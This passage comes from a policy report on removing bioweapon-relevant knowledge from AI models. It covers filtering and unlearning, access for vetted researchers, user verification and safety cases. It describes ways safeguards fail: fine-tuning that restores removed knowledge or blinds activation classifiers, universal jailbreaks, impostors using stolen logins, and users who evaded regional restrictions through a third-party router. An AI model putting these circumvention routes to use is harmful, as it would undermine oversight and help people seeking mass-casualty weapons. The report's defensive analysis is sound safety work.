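A customer who wanted to restore the knowledge missing from a filtered model would have to upload it. EleutherAI's test attack used 24,453 threat-related papers and recovered the knowledge only partly. A provider that screens uploads should notice a collection like that. Filtering therefore makes an attack easier to detect, whereas a small set of harmless-looking examples might be enough to weaken an unfiltered model's refusals. Unlearning gives the provider less of this advantage, because training on small or unrelated sets of examples has often brought the knowledge back.

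Fine-tuning may also weaken the newest classifiers. In Anthropic's final system, a detector that uses the guarded model's activations selects which exchanges go to a second, more compute-intensive classifier. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so the detector may miss a hazardous exchange, and the second classifier would then never check it. The provider should test the detector on fine-tuned models or send all their traffic to the second classifier. That classifier normally receives about 5.5 percent of traffic, so it would have about 18 times as much to check for those customers. The added compute may be acceptable if few customers fine-tune.

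If the provider has agreed not to store the model's answers to a customer, the limit of about ten answers per account in the calculation above no longer applies. Removal can partly make up for the missing records, but the provider can do the same with less burden on other users by requiring anyone who wants help with advanced biology to accept logging or stricter blocking.

### A decision procedure

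A developer with secure weights can work through the following questions in order.

1. **How dangerous is the knowledge?** Test a helpful-only version, with the tools that users will have, on realistic tasks. If it gives little help beyond what people can already find, removal isn't worth its cost. If it could help someone cause mass casualties, continue.
2. **Can the model search?** Run the same tasks on versions with and without the knowledge, both with search turned on. An unlearned copy is good enough for a first comparison. If both versions do equally well, screen the search results instead of paying for removal. If the version without the knowledge does clearly worse, removal may be useful even for agents.
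3. **Can customers fine-tune it?** If so, filter the data before pretraining, or offer fine-tuning only on a less capable model. If the model is already finished, repeat unlearning after every customer's run and test the result.
4. **What gets past the classifiers?** Collect the successful attacks from bounty programs and outside experts. Replay them on the version without the knowledge, have skilled testers attack that version from scratch, and count the useful answers.
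5. **How much science does removal cost?** Give both versions questions from working biologists and count the correct answers that are lost. Then make the classifiers stricter until they prevent as much harm as removal would, and count how many of the same questions they block. Classifiers also have a cost here, and Anthropic found that its activation detector flagged more harmless scientific requests than its other classifiers did. Choose whichever option loses fewer good answers.
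6. **What result would reverse the decision?** Write it down before testing, so that neither the cost of a filter nor a release date influences the standard.

The invented example shows how much the answers to the second and fourth questions can change the result. It includes only harm done through the API.

| Situation | Harm that removal prevents |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 33.1 |
| Better classifiers, which fail on 10% of expert attempts instead of 50% | 13.1 |
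| The same classifiers, with search supplying the missing facts in half the cases that removal would have stopped | 6.6 |

A filter with 10 units of downsides would be worth using in the first two situations but not in the third.

If a finished model has strong classifiers and access to search, and doesn't offer fine-tuning, the published evidence favors leaving the knowledge in. If the developer is about to pretrain a model, a narrow filter is usually worth including, because it takes little compute and small-scale tests have found little harm to performance in other subjects. The filter should cover specific, hard-to-find hazards and leave general biology alone. A broad filter would need much stronger evidence, since Wei's account suggests that it could greatly reduce the model's usefulness for science.

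A developer that leaves the knowledge in might agree in advance to reconsider if outside experts find a universal jailbreak and if, with search turned on, removing the knowledge would have made at least half of the jailbroken answers useless. A developer that chooses a narrow filter might agree to drop it from the next model if the filter makes no measurable difference to the jailbroken answers, or if biologists lose more correct answers to it than they would to a stricter classifier.

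## How to give vetted users the removed knowledge

Even a narrow filter removes some knowledge that scientists need. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A vaccine researcher may therefore want the same details about growing a virus that a developer most wants to keep from everyone else.

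Anthropic routes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5, a general-purpose model, to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. But Fable 5 can still answer these requests, so the company can lift the restriction for people it trusts. Switching off the classifiers around a model trained on filtered data achieves much less, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The developer has to supply that knowledge through a second model, a collection of documents or an extra set of weights.

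### A second model for approved users

Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues proposed a form of structured access in which the public gets an unlearned model and approved users get the original. The service checks the user's account and sends each request to the matching model. This routing is not hard to build, since Anthropic already moves requests between Fable 5 and Opus 5 automatically.

A developer that used unlearning can keep the original weights as the second model, but one that filtered its data has to make one. Pretraining twice would roughly double the largest expense. It is cheaper to pretrain once on filtered data, then train a copy on the documents the filter removed. However, the filtered model's resistance to relearning hinders the developer as well as a thief. The developer has more computing power than most thieves and the full set of removed documents, but it would still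 need to test whether the copy matches an unfiltered model.

This design should give the best answers, because the model can combine the restored knowledge with everything else it knows. It also creates a complete copy of the model that someone could steal. That copy has to run on connected servers to answer requests, while an archived copy can stay offline.

The earlier invented example shows how much protection the second copy can cost. At a 1 percent yearly chance of theft, removal saved 10 units of harm a year from stolen weights. A thief with a complete model would cause 2,000 units (200 successes at 10 units each), so if there is also a separate 0.5 percent chance that someone steals the second model, the expected harm rises by

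0.005 × 2,000 = 10 units a year

and the saving is gone. The second model therefore has to be less than half as likely to be stolen as the public one. Running it on a few closely guarded servers may achieve that, since it serves far fewer people.

### A filtered model with a restricted database

In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI suggests leaving the knowledge out of every model and keeping it in a database that the model can read only when it is working for a trusted user. A request would go through four steps:

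1. The service checks whether the user has approval, and for which subjects.
2. It searches only the documents that the approval covers.
3. It adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.
4. The filtered model writes an answer from those passages, and the service logs which ones it used.

For everyone else, the service never searches the collection.

The database works because a filtered model can still use text it is given, as the open-book test showed. An attacker who supplies a paper can exploit this too, but the developer decides who gets access to the database. A virologist who already has the right papers may not need the database, provided the input classifier lets the papers through.

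Circuit breaking would interfere with giving approved users the removed knowledge, because it also disrupts the model's use of text from the developer's own database. A developer that wants both filtering and circuit breaking has to turn circuit breaking off for these users. This might be fairly easy, because circuit breaking trains only a small adapter. The service could run the filtered model with the adapter for the public and without it for approved users, though nobody has published a test of this arrangement.

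A database can supply only what somebody has written down, but much laboratory skill consists of knowing what to do when a procedure fails. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this skill in which scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication, and then wrote three questions about errors in each. A collection of published papers would probably be little help with such questions. Further training may help more than a database. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further on biology, scored 63.2 percent on another test based on real laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8 percent for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI did not report how GPT-5.5 would have done with a good database.

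For the database restriction to work, ordinary users must also be unable to find the same papers elsewhere. They might find them through the free plugin that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced, which connects the company's models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. The design makes most sense for unpublished or hard-to-find material, combined with screening of what the public model retrieves.

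Someone who steals the weights gets only the filtered model. The database could help a thief restore the removed knowledge, as could the filter's record of removed documents. The developer should therefore keep the database on systems that don't share administrators or passwords with the systems that hold the weights.

### Weights that load only with permission

A developer that uses gradient routing could keep the reserved part of the model in a separate file instead of deleting it, and load it only for approved users. It could also train an adapter on the removed documents and switch it on only for those users. Either way, the service runs one large model and adds a smaller set of weights for some requests.

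This could combine the answer quality of a second model with much of the control of a database, particularly if each subject had its own adapter. The evidence is thin, though, because the tests of gradient routing used small models and measured what was left after deletion, not how useful the complete model would be to a working virologist.

A small file is also easier to steal. Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic from its servers to 1 megabyte per second. A 1-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out, while an adapter one-hundredth the size would take less than three hours. The adapter is useless without the model it was trained for, so its theft matters most if the general weights have already leaked.

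The table compares the three designs. In every case, someone who steals only the public model's weights gets a model without the removed knowledge.

| | Second model | Restricted database | Separable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | Probably the best | Good on written facts, weaker on practical problems | Unknown at flagship scale |
| What a thief gets from the restricted part | A complete model | The removed documents | A small file that needs the public model's weights |
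| What an impostor gets | Answers on every removed subject | Answers, and perhaps passages, on the approved subjects | Answers on the subjects whose weights are loaded |
| Main cost | Extra training and separate servers | Choosing, storing and searching the documents | A special training method or one adapter per subject |
| Withdrawing one user's access | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Withdrawing one topic | More training or unlearning | Delete the documents | Remove that adapter, if the topic has its own |

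### How companies verify users

All three designs depend on telling a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one. The companies' current programs show what that involves.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, a real affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must name someone to manage insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives institutions that have service agreements with the company more detailed dual-use answers, but still blocks help with weapons.

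GPT-Rosalind has stricter entry requirements and looser controls after approval. OpenAI reviews an organization's purpose, governance and security before approving it, and adds business verification and compliance screening for non-government applicants. The organization must limit use to staff with a legitimate need. The model still refuses requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, but no classifier blocks its answers in real time. If an impostor got in, the only remaining safeguards would be the model's own refusals and monitoring that could detect misuse later.

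Cybersecurity programs are further along. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from limiting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
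| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests and development of attack tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red-team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest level. Customers in the program must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

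Verifying a biologist's identity doesn't rule out misuse, because a real scientist can have a harmful purpose. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports on suspicious requests that looked like research, including one for help with a grant proposal for gain-of-function work on the chikungunya virus. In one case, Anthropic found that researchers had gotten around its regional restrictions by using an outside platform, which automatically sent rejected requests to another AI model. A program therefore has to check whether each user's requests fit the approved project, as well as who the user is.

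Strict vetting also excludes legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that only some US organizations can use Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, although the company plans to expand access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, recommends matching the controls to each tool's risk and maintaining equitable access. If knowledge has been removed from the public model, a small laboratory that can't pass the vetting can't get that knowledge from the public model.

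### Different weights or looser safeguards

Some of these programs do use different weights, but none is publicly known to restore knowledge that a developer removed from its general model.

| Access | What changes for approved users | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Some dual-use answers from the mainline models | Apparently not |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | More biology training, fewer refusals, no real-time blocking | Yes |
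| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Classifiers block less defensive work | Apparently not |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Training that makes the model more permissive | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Looser safeguards than Fable 5.1 | No |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 comes closest to the second-model design. But OpenAI presents its extra training as an addition to GPT-5.5, not as the return of filtered text, and did not specifically train the model on virology. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro does better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber's additional training mainly affects which requests the model accepts and is not meant to increase its abilities much.

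Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 apart from the safeguards. The company therefore has no second set of weights to guard, but anyone who steals Fable 5.1 also gets all the knowledge in Mythos 5.1. If the public model were filtered, a thief would get less from it, but the company would also have to guard the place where the removed knowledge is kept.

### One laboratory request and one stolen login

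Suppose a vaccine laboratory asks why its weakened virus strain grows poorly in a new cell type. The public model was trained on filtered data, so it can offer only general advice about cell culture. The figures below are invented.

If the service also runs a second model that still has the removed knowledge, it can recognize the researcher's account and send the question to that model. The second model can suggest likely causes even if nobody has published on that exact combination of strain and cells.

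If the knowledge is in a restricted database, the laboratory's approval covers one family of viruses, or 600 of the 24,000 documents. The service finds five relevant passages, and the model explains what they imply. If a paper describes the problem, the answer may be as good as the second model's and easier to check, but otherwise it will be little better than the public model's.

With separable weights, the service loads the adapter for that family of viruses. The answer could match the second model's, but only if the adapter holds enough of the knowledge.

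Suppose someone steals the researcher's login and asks 50 questions a day. The laboratory notices after four days and takes another day to report it. The developer closes the account immediately, but the impostor has already asked 250 questions.

| Design | What the impostor could obtain in five days |
|---|---|
| Second model | 250 answers on any removed subject |
| Restricted database | 250 answers based on up to 600 documents, with the other 23,400 out of reach |
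| Separable weights | 250 answers on one family of viruses |

The database exposes the least if it hides the passages and limits how many documents an account can use. With a limit of 20 new documents a day, the impostor would reach at most 100. Without such limits, the impostor could copy much of the approved collection and keep it after losing access. A developer could also reduce the second model's exposure by having a classifier block questions outside the laboratory's approved subject, but the protection would then depend on the classifier.

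Login rules can limit how long a thief has access, even if nobody notices the theft. API keys at the Defense level of Anthropic's cyber program expire within seven days, so a thief with only a key could ask at most 350 questions at this rate. From December 15, 2026, the program will not allow API keys at that level. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive cyber models, which makes the first theft harder. These measures do not stop an approved researcher from misusing the account.

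Five days of access would help an expert who lacks one fact more than it would help a beginner, who could no longer ask why an experiment failed in the third month.

Before building a second model, a developer should give the filtered model a trial database of the removed knowledge and compare how well it and an unfiltered model answer working biologists' questions. If the scores are close, the database is the better choice because no unfiltered model has to be online. If the filtered model with the database falls short mainly on practical troubleshooting, the developer can reserve a second model for the few laboratories that need that help.

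## How to justify and maintain a claim that the safeguards suffice

A developer that has chosen its safeguards still has to show its managers, and perhaps a regulator, that the safeguards together are good enough. Other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that the operator maintains until it retires the system.

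*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a case from claims, evidence, arguments that connect the two, and "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. An argument may split a broad claim into narrower ones, or replace it with something testable, such as a score on harmless stand-in tasks. Each step adds an assumption, for instance that the narrower claims cover every danger or that the stand-in tasks resemble the real ones.

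### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not help an attacker enough to matter, even with no safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for this kind of argument, using cyberattacks as the hazard. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm, chooses test tasks for each, and shows that the model falls short on them.

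The premise of a safeguards argument is that the model could help with misuse, and the conclusion is that the safeguards stop enough of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an assistant offered through an API.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses both inability arguments and arguments based on safeguards. For weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, it argues that the risk from chemical and biological weapons is low because the models have limited capabilities. For stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, it relies on classifiers, vetting, jailbreak bounties and security for the model weights. But for novel weapons, it makes an inability argument even for Opus 4.6.

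Part of the evidence for this division is a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. A group with only the internet scored 25 percent. Groups that also had a Claude model without safeguards scored higher, at 42 percent with Sonnet 4 (±11 points) and 63 percent with Opus 4 (±13 points). The Opus 4 result was 2.53 times the control score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. A developer may therefore have to stop relying on an inability argument before any test proves that the model is dangerous.

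Further evidence counts against inability arguments for current models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or above, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them.

### What removal adds to each argument

Removing knowledge could in principle make an inability argument possible again, but only if demanding tests fail to recover the capability. Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to draw out as much capability as the relevant attacker could. For sophisticated attackers, that includes fine-tuning the model and connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

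Most unlearning fails this test because fine-tuning restores the knowledge. Filtering does better, and EleutherAI cites several papers that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. But a filtered model can still use what it finds with a search tool. A relearning test also covers only attackers whose fine-tuning text is no better than the evaluators', and a state may have better specialist text. Nothing published so far shows that removing knowledge can support an inability claim for a flagship model with search.

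In a safeguards argument, even weak removal can count for something. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk with a given assistant as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts and D is the damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

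Classifiers, refusals and bans enter the formula as lost time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day when nothing blocks them, r requests take r/Q days. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

As an invented example, suppose that 100 answers take 20 days to collect and give a novice a 4 percent chance of success. If the safeguards add 80 days, the novice reaches 4 percent only after 100 days, and many people will have given up by then. Suppose filtering or unlearning makes the answers worse, so that the same 100 give only a 1 percent chance. The risk then falls by three-quarters, both from people who persist and from anyone who finds a jailbreak that avoids the 80-day delay.

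Removal can also give the developer more time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and with their example settings the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit. If the risk rose steadily and removal halved its rate of increase, the developer would have six months. To count this extra time in its justification, the developer has to show that the removal still works under the same jailbreak.

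### Counting the same protection twice

A developer can easily count the effect of removal twice, particularly if one team tests the model's capabilities and another tests the safeguards. Suppose that 1,000 attempts would all succeed against an unfiltered model with no safeguards, and that 400 would succeed with removal alone. If the other safeguards let through 6 percent of attempts, independently of removal, then 24 attempts succeed against the finished service (1,000 × 40% × 6%).

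The capability team tests the filtered model without refusals or classifiers and correctly reports 400 successes. The safeguards team attacks the finished service and correctly reports that 2.4 percent of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If a manager then multiplies the two results, the estimate is

400 × 2.4% = 9.6

which is less than half the true number. Removal has already reduced 1,000 to 400, and it is also part of the reason why the safeguards team found only 2.4 percent. The developer should use either 1,000 × 2.4% or 400 × 6%, both of which give 24. If the failures are not independent, the 6 percent has to be the other safeguards' failure rate on the 400 attempts that removal does not stop.

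Clymer and colleagues' proposed method allows this mistake. They grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the "pre-mitigation" assistant's answer. For a filtered model, "pre-mitigation" could mean an unfiltered model, or the filtered model without refusals and classifiers. The developer should choose one meaning at the start and use it in both the capability test and the safeguards test.

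### A sample case for known biological weapons

The table sets out a case using the invented figures from the earlier calculation. The developer will accept 60 units of expected harm a year: 35 from use through the API, 15 from stolen weights and 10 from everything else. Without removal, at the table's rates of failure and theft, expected harm would be 60 units from API use and 25 from stolen weights, so both branches of the case depend on removal.

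| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds at most 60 units of harm a year | Branches A, B and C | A total above 60 |
| A. Use through the API adds at most 35 units | A1 to A5, and an estimate of 1,000 attempts a year | Signs of many more attempts |
| A1. The test requests cover the help an attacker needs | Lists of hazards from two separate groups of experts | A necessary step missing from both lists |
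| A2. The other safeguards let through at most 6% of attempts | Attacks by skilled testers on the service with an unfiltered model | A universal jailbreak |
| A3. Removal fails on at most 58% of the attempts that get through | The same attacks, and new ones, on the service with the filtered model and search turned on | Answers as useful as the unfiltered model's |
| A4. All traffic passes through the safeguards | Logs from every product and a list of exempt accounts | A group of users with no classifiers |
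| A5. The developer can fix a failure before harm exceeds the limit | Timed repair drills and a simulated jailbreak | A repair slower than the simulation allows |
| B. Stolen weights add at most 15 units | B1 to B3 | A known theft |
| B1. The chance of theft is at most 1% a year | Outside security audits and trial break-ins | A successful break-in, or a likely attacker that the defenses can't stop |
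| B2. Removal defeats at least half of a thief's attempts | Tests that combine fine-tuning with supplied papers | Affordable relearning that restores useful answers |
| B3. The chance that someone steals a complete copy is at most 0.25% a year | An inventory of all copies and their protection | A forgotten backup |
| C. All other routes add at most 10 units | Outside review of use by staff, insiders and fine-tuning customers | A route that nobody listed |

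Claim B2 is the weakest, because no combination of safeguards in EleutherAI's experiments withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. If the developer takes no credit for removal, branch B comes to 25 units, and the developer would have to reduce the total chance of theft from 1.25 to 0.75 percent a year. B1 is also hard to support. Anthropic claims only that its weights would be difficult for most attackers to steal, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

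There is also little evidence for the estimate of 1,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but selected cases can't show how many attempts went unnoticed.

Anthropic has already had the kind of failure that would defeat A4. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, its blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The classifiers were still off in February 2026, when Anthropic judged in its report that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Removal would have protected this traffic too, provided the platforms used the filtered model, because nobody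 has to switch it on for each product.

Researchers disagree about whether a case should contain numbers. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit because they think a numerical one would suggest a rigor that nobody can yet achieve. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it better than no model. Nobody should trust the total in the table, but the numbers are useful for finding which claims the conclusion depends on.

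Outsiders should also check the reasoning. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined another part of Anthropic's February report in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. On biology, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's judgment on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could substitute for expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. It recommends new tests developed with third parties, more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments.

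### When to test again

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Some changes can suddenly invalidate a claim, so the developer should run new tests after such changes as well as on a schedule.

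| Event | What may no longer be true | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New search tool or database | The model can't get the missing facts | The same tasks on filtered and unfiltered models, with the tool on |
| Further training or compression | The knowledge is still missing and refusals still work | Removal and refusals in the version that customers will use |
| New fine-tuning service | Users can't restore the knowledge | The model after harmless and hostile fine-tuning |
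| More capable successor | The model can't infer the missing facts | Whole research tasks, with more time to reason |
| Newly recognized hazard | The filter, classifiers and test requests cover the danger | A search of the training data, then new requests on the topic |
| New classifier or exemption | The other safeguards' failure rate and coverage | New attacks and a check of the logs |

The whole system needs testing whenever the model gains a new tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that agents connected to biological databases, software or laboratory equipment need their own safeguards in addition to those on the model.

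A developer can reasonably reuse results from an earlier model when they lead to more protection. For example, Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6, and instead requires the stronger safeguards for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. But the developer can't assume that a filter still works because it worked for an earlier model.

Changes to the safeguards can also affect whether the claim still holds. Anthropic runs a dedicated bounty program before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. It has also given less priority to offline monitoring, which it did not find actionable enough. A developer whose case relied on such monitoring would have to revise the case before giving the monitoring less priority.

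### How long repairs take

A classifier is much easier to repair than a data filter. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its classifiers and its model every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and a threat that needs only a few answers from the model could cause harm sooner.

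| Problem | Repair | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper in the developer's search index | Delete it | Hours |
| Classifier misses a kind of request | Update the classifier in service | One to ten days by Anthropic's estimate, longer for a fundamental flaw |
| Data filter missed a topic | Unlearn the topic and repeat the tests | Days to weeks |
| Data filter missed a topic, and the weights must resist relearning | Filter again and pretrain a new model | Probably months for a flagship |
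| Fault in a stolen copy | None | The developer can't reach the copy |

These times are rough judgments, except for Anthropic's estimate. For comparison, one of EleutherAI's small models would take about eight days to pretrain on 80 GPUs, and a flagship model needs far more computation.

A developer that discovers a topic that its data filter missed should first update the classifier to cover it, then unlearn the topic in the deployed model, and filter it from the next model's training data. Until the next model replaces the current one, the developer can't claim in its safety case that removal protects against misuse of stolen weights on this topic, because a thief may be able to reverse the unlearning.

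If no repair is fast enough, the developer has to restrict access or withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues list the strong incentives against doing so as a defeater. The case should state in advance which finding would lead to withdrawal and who can order it, preferably someone who isn't responsible for sales.

The developer has to choose a filter for the next model before it can test that model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a similar point in a project, when the decision is whether to fund more work. The claim in that case is only that a safety argument will be possible if the planned controls work and the tests meet their objectives, not that the system is safe to deploy. A developer could write the same kind of provisional case for a filter, using results from small models, and set the scores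 that the finished model must reach before release.
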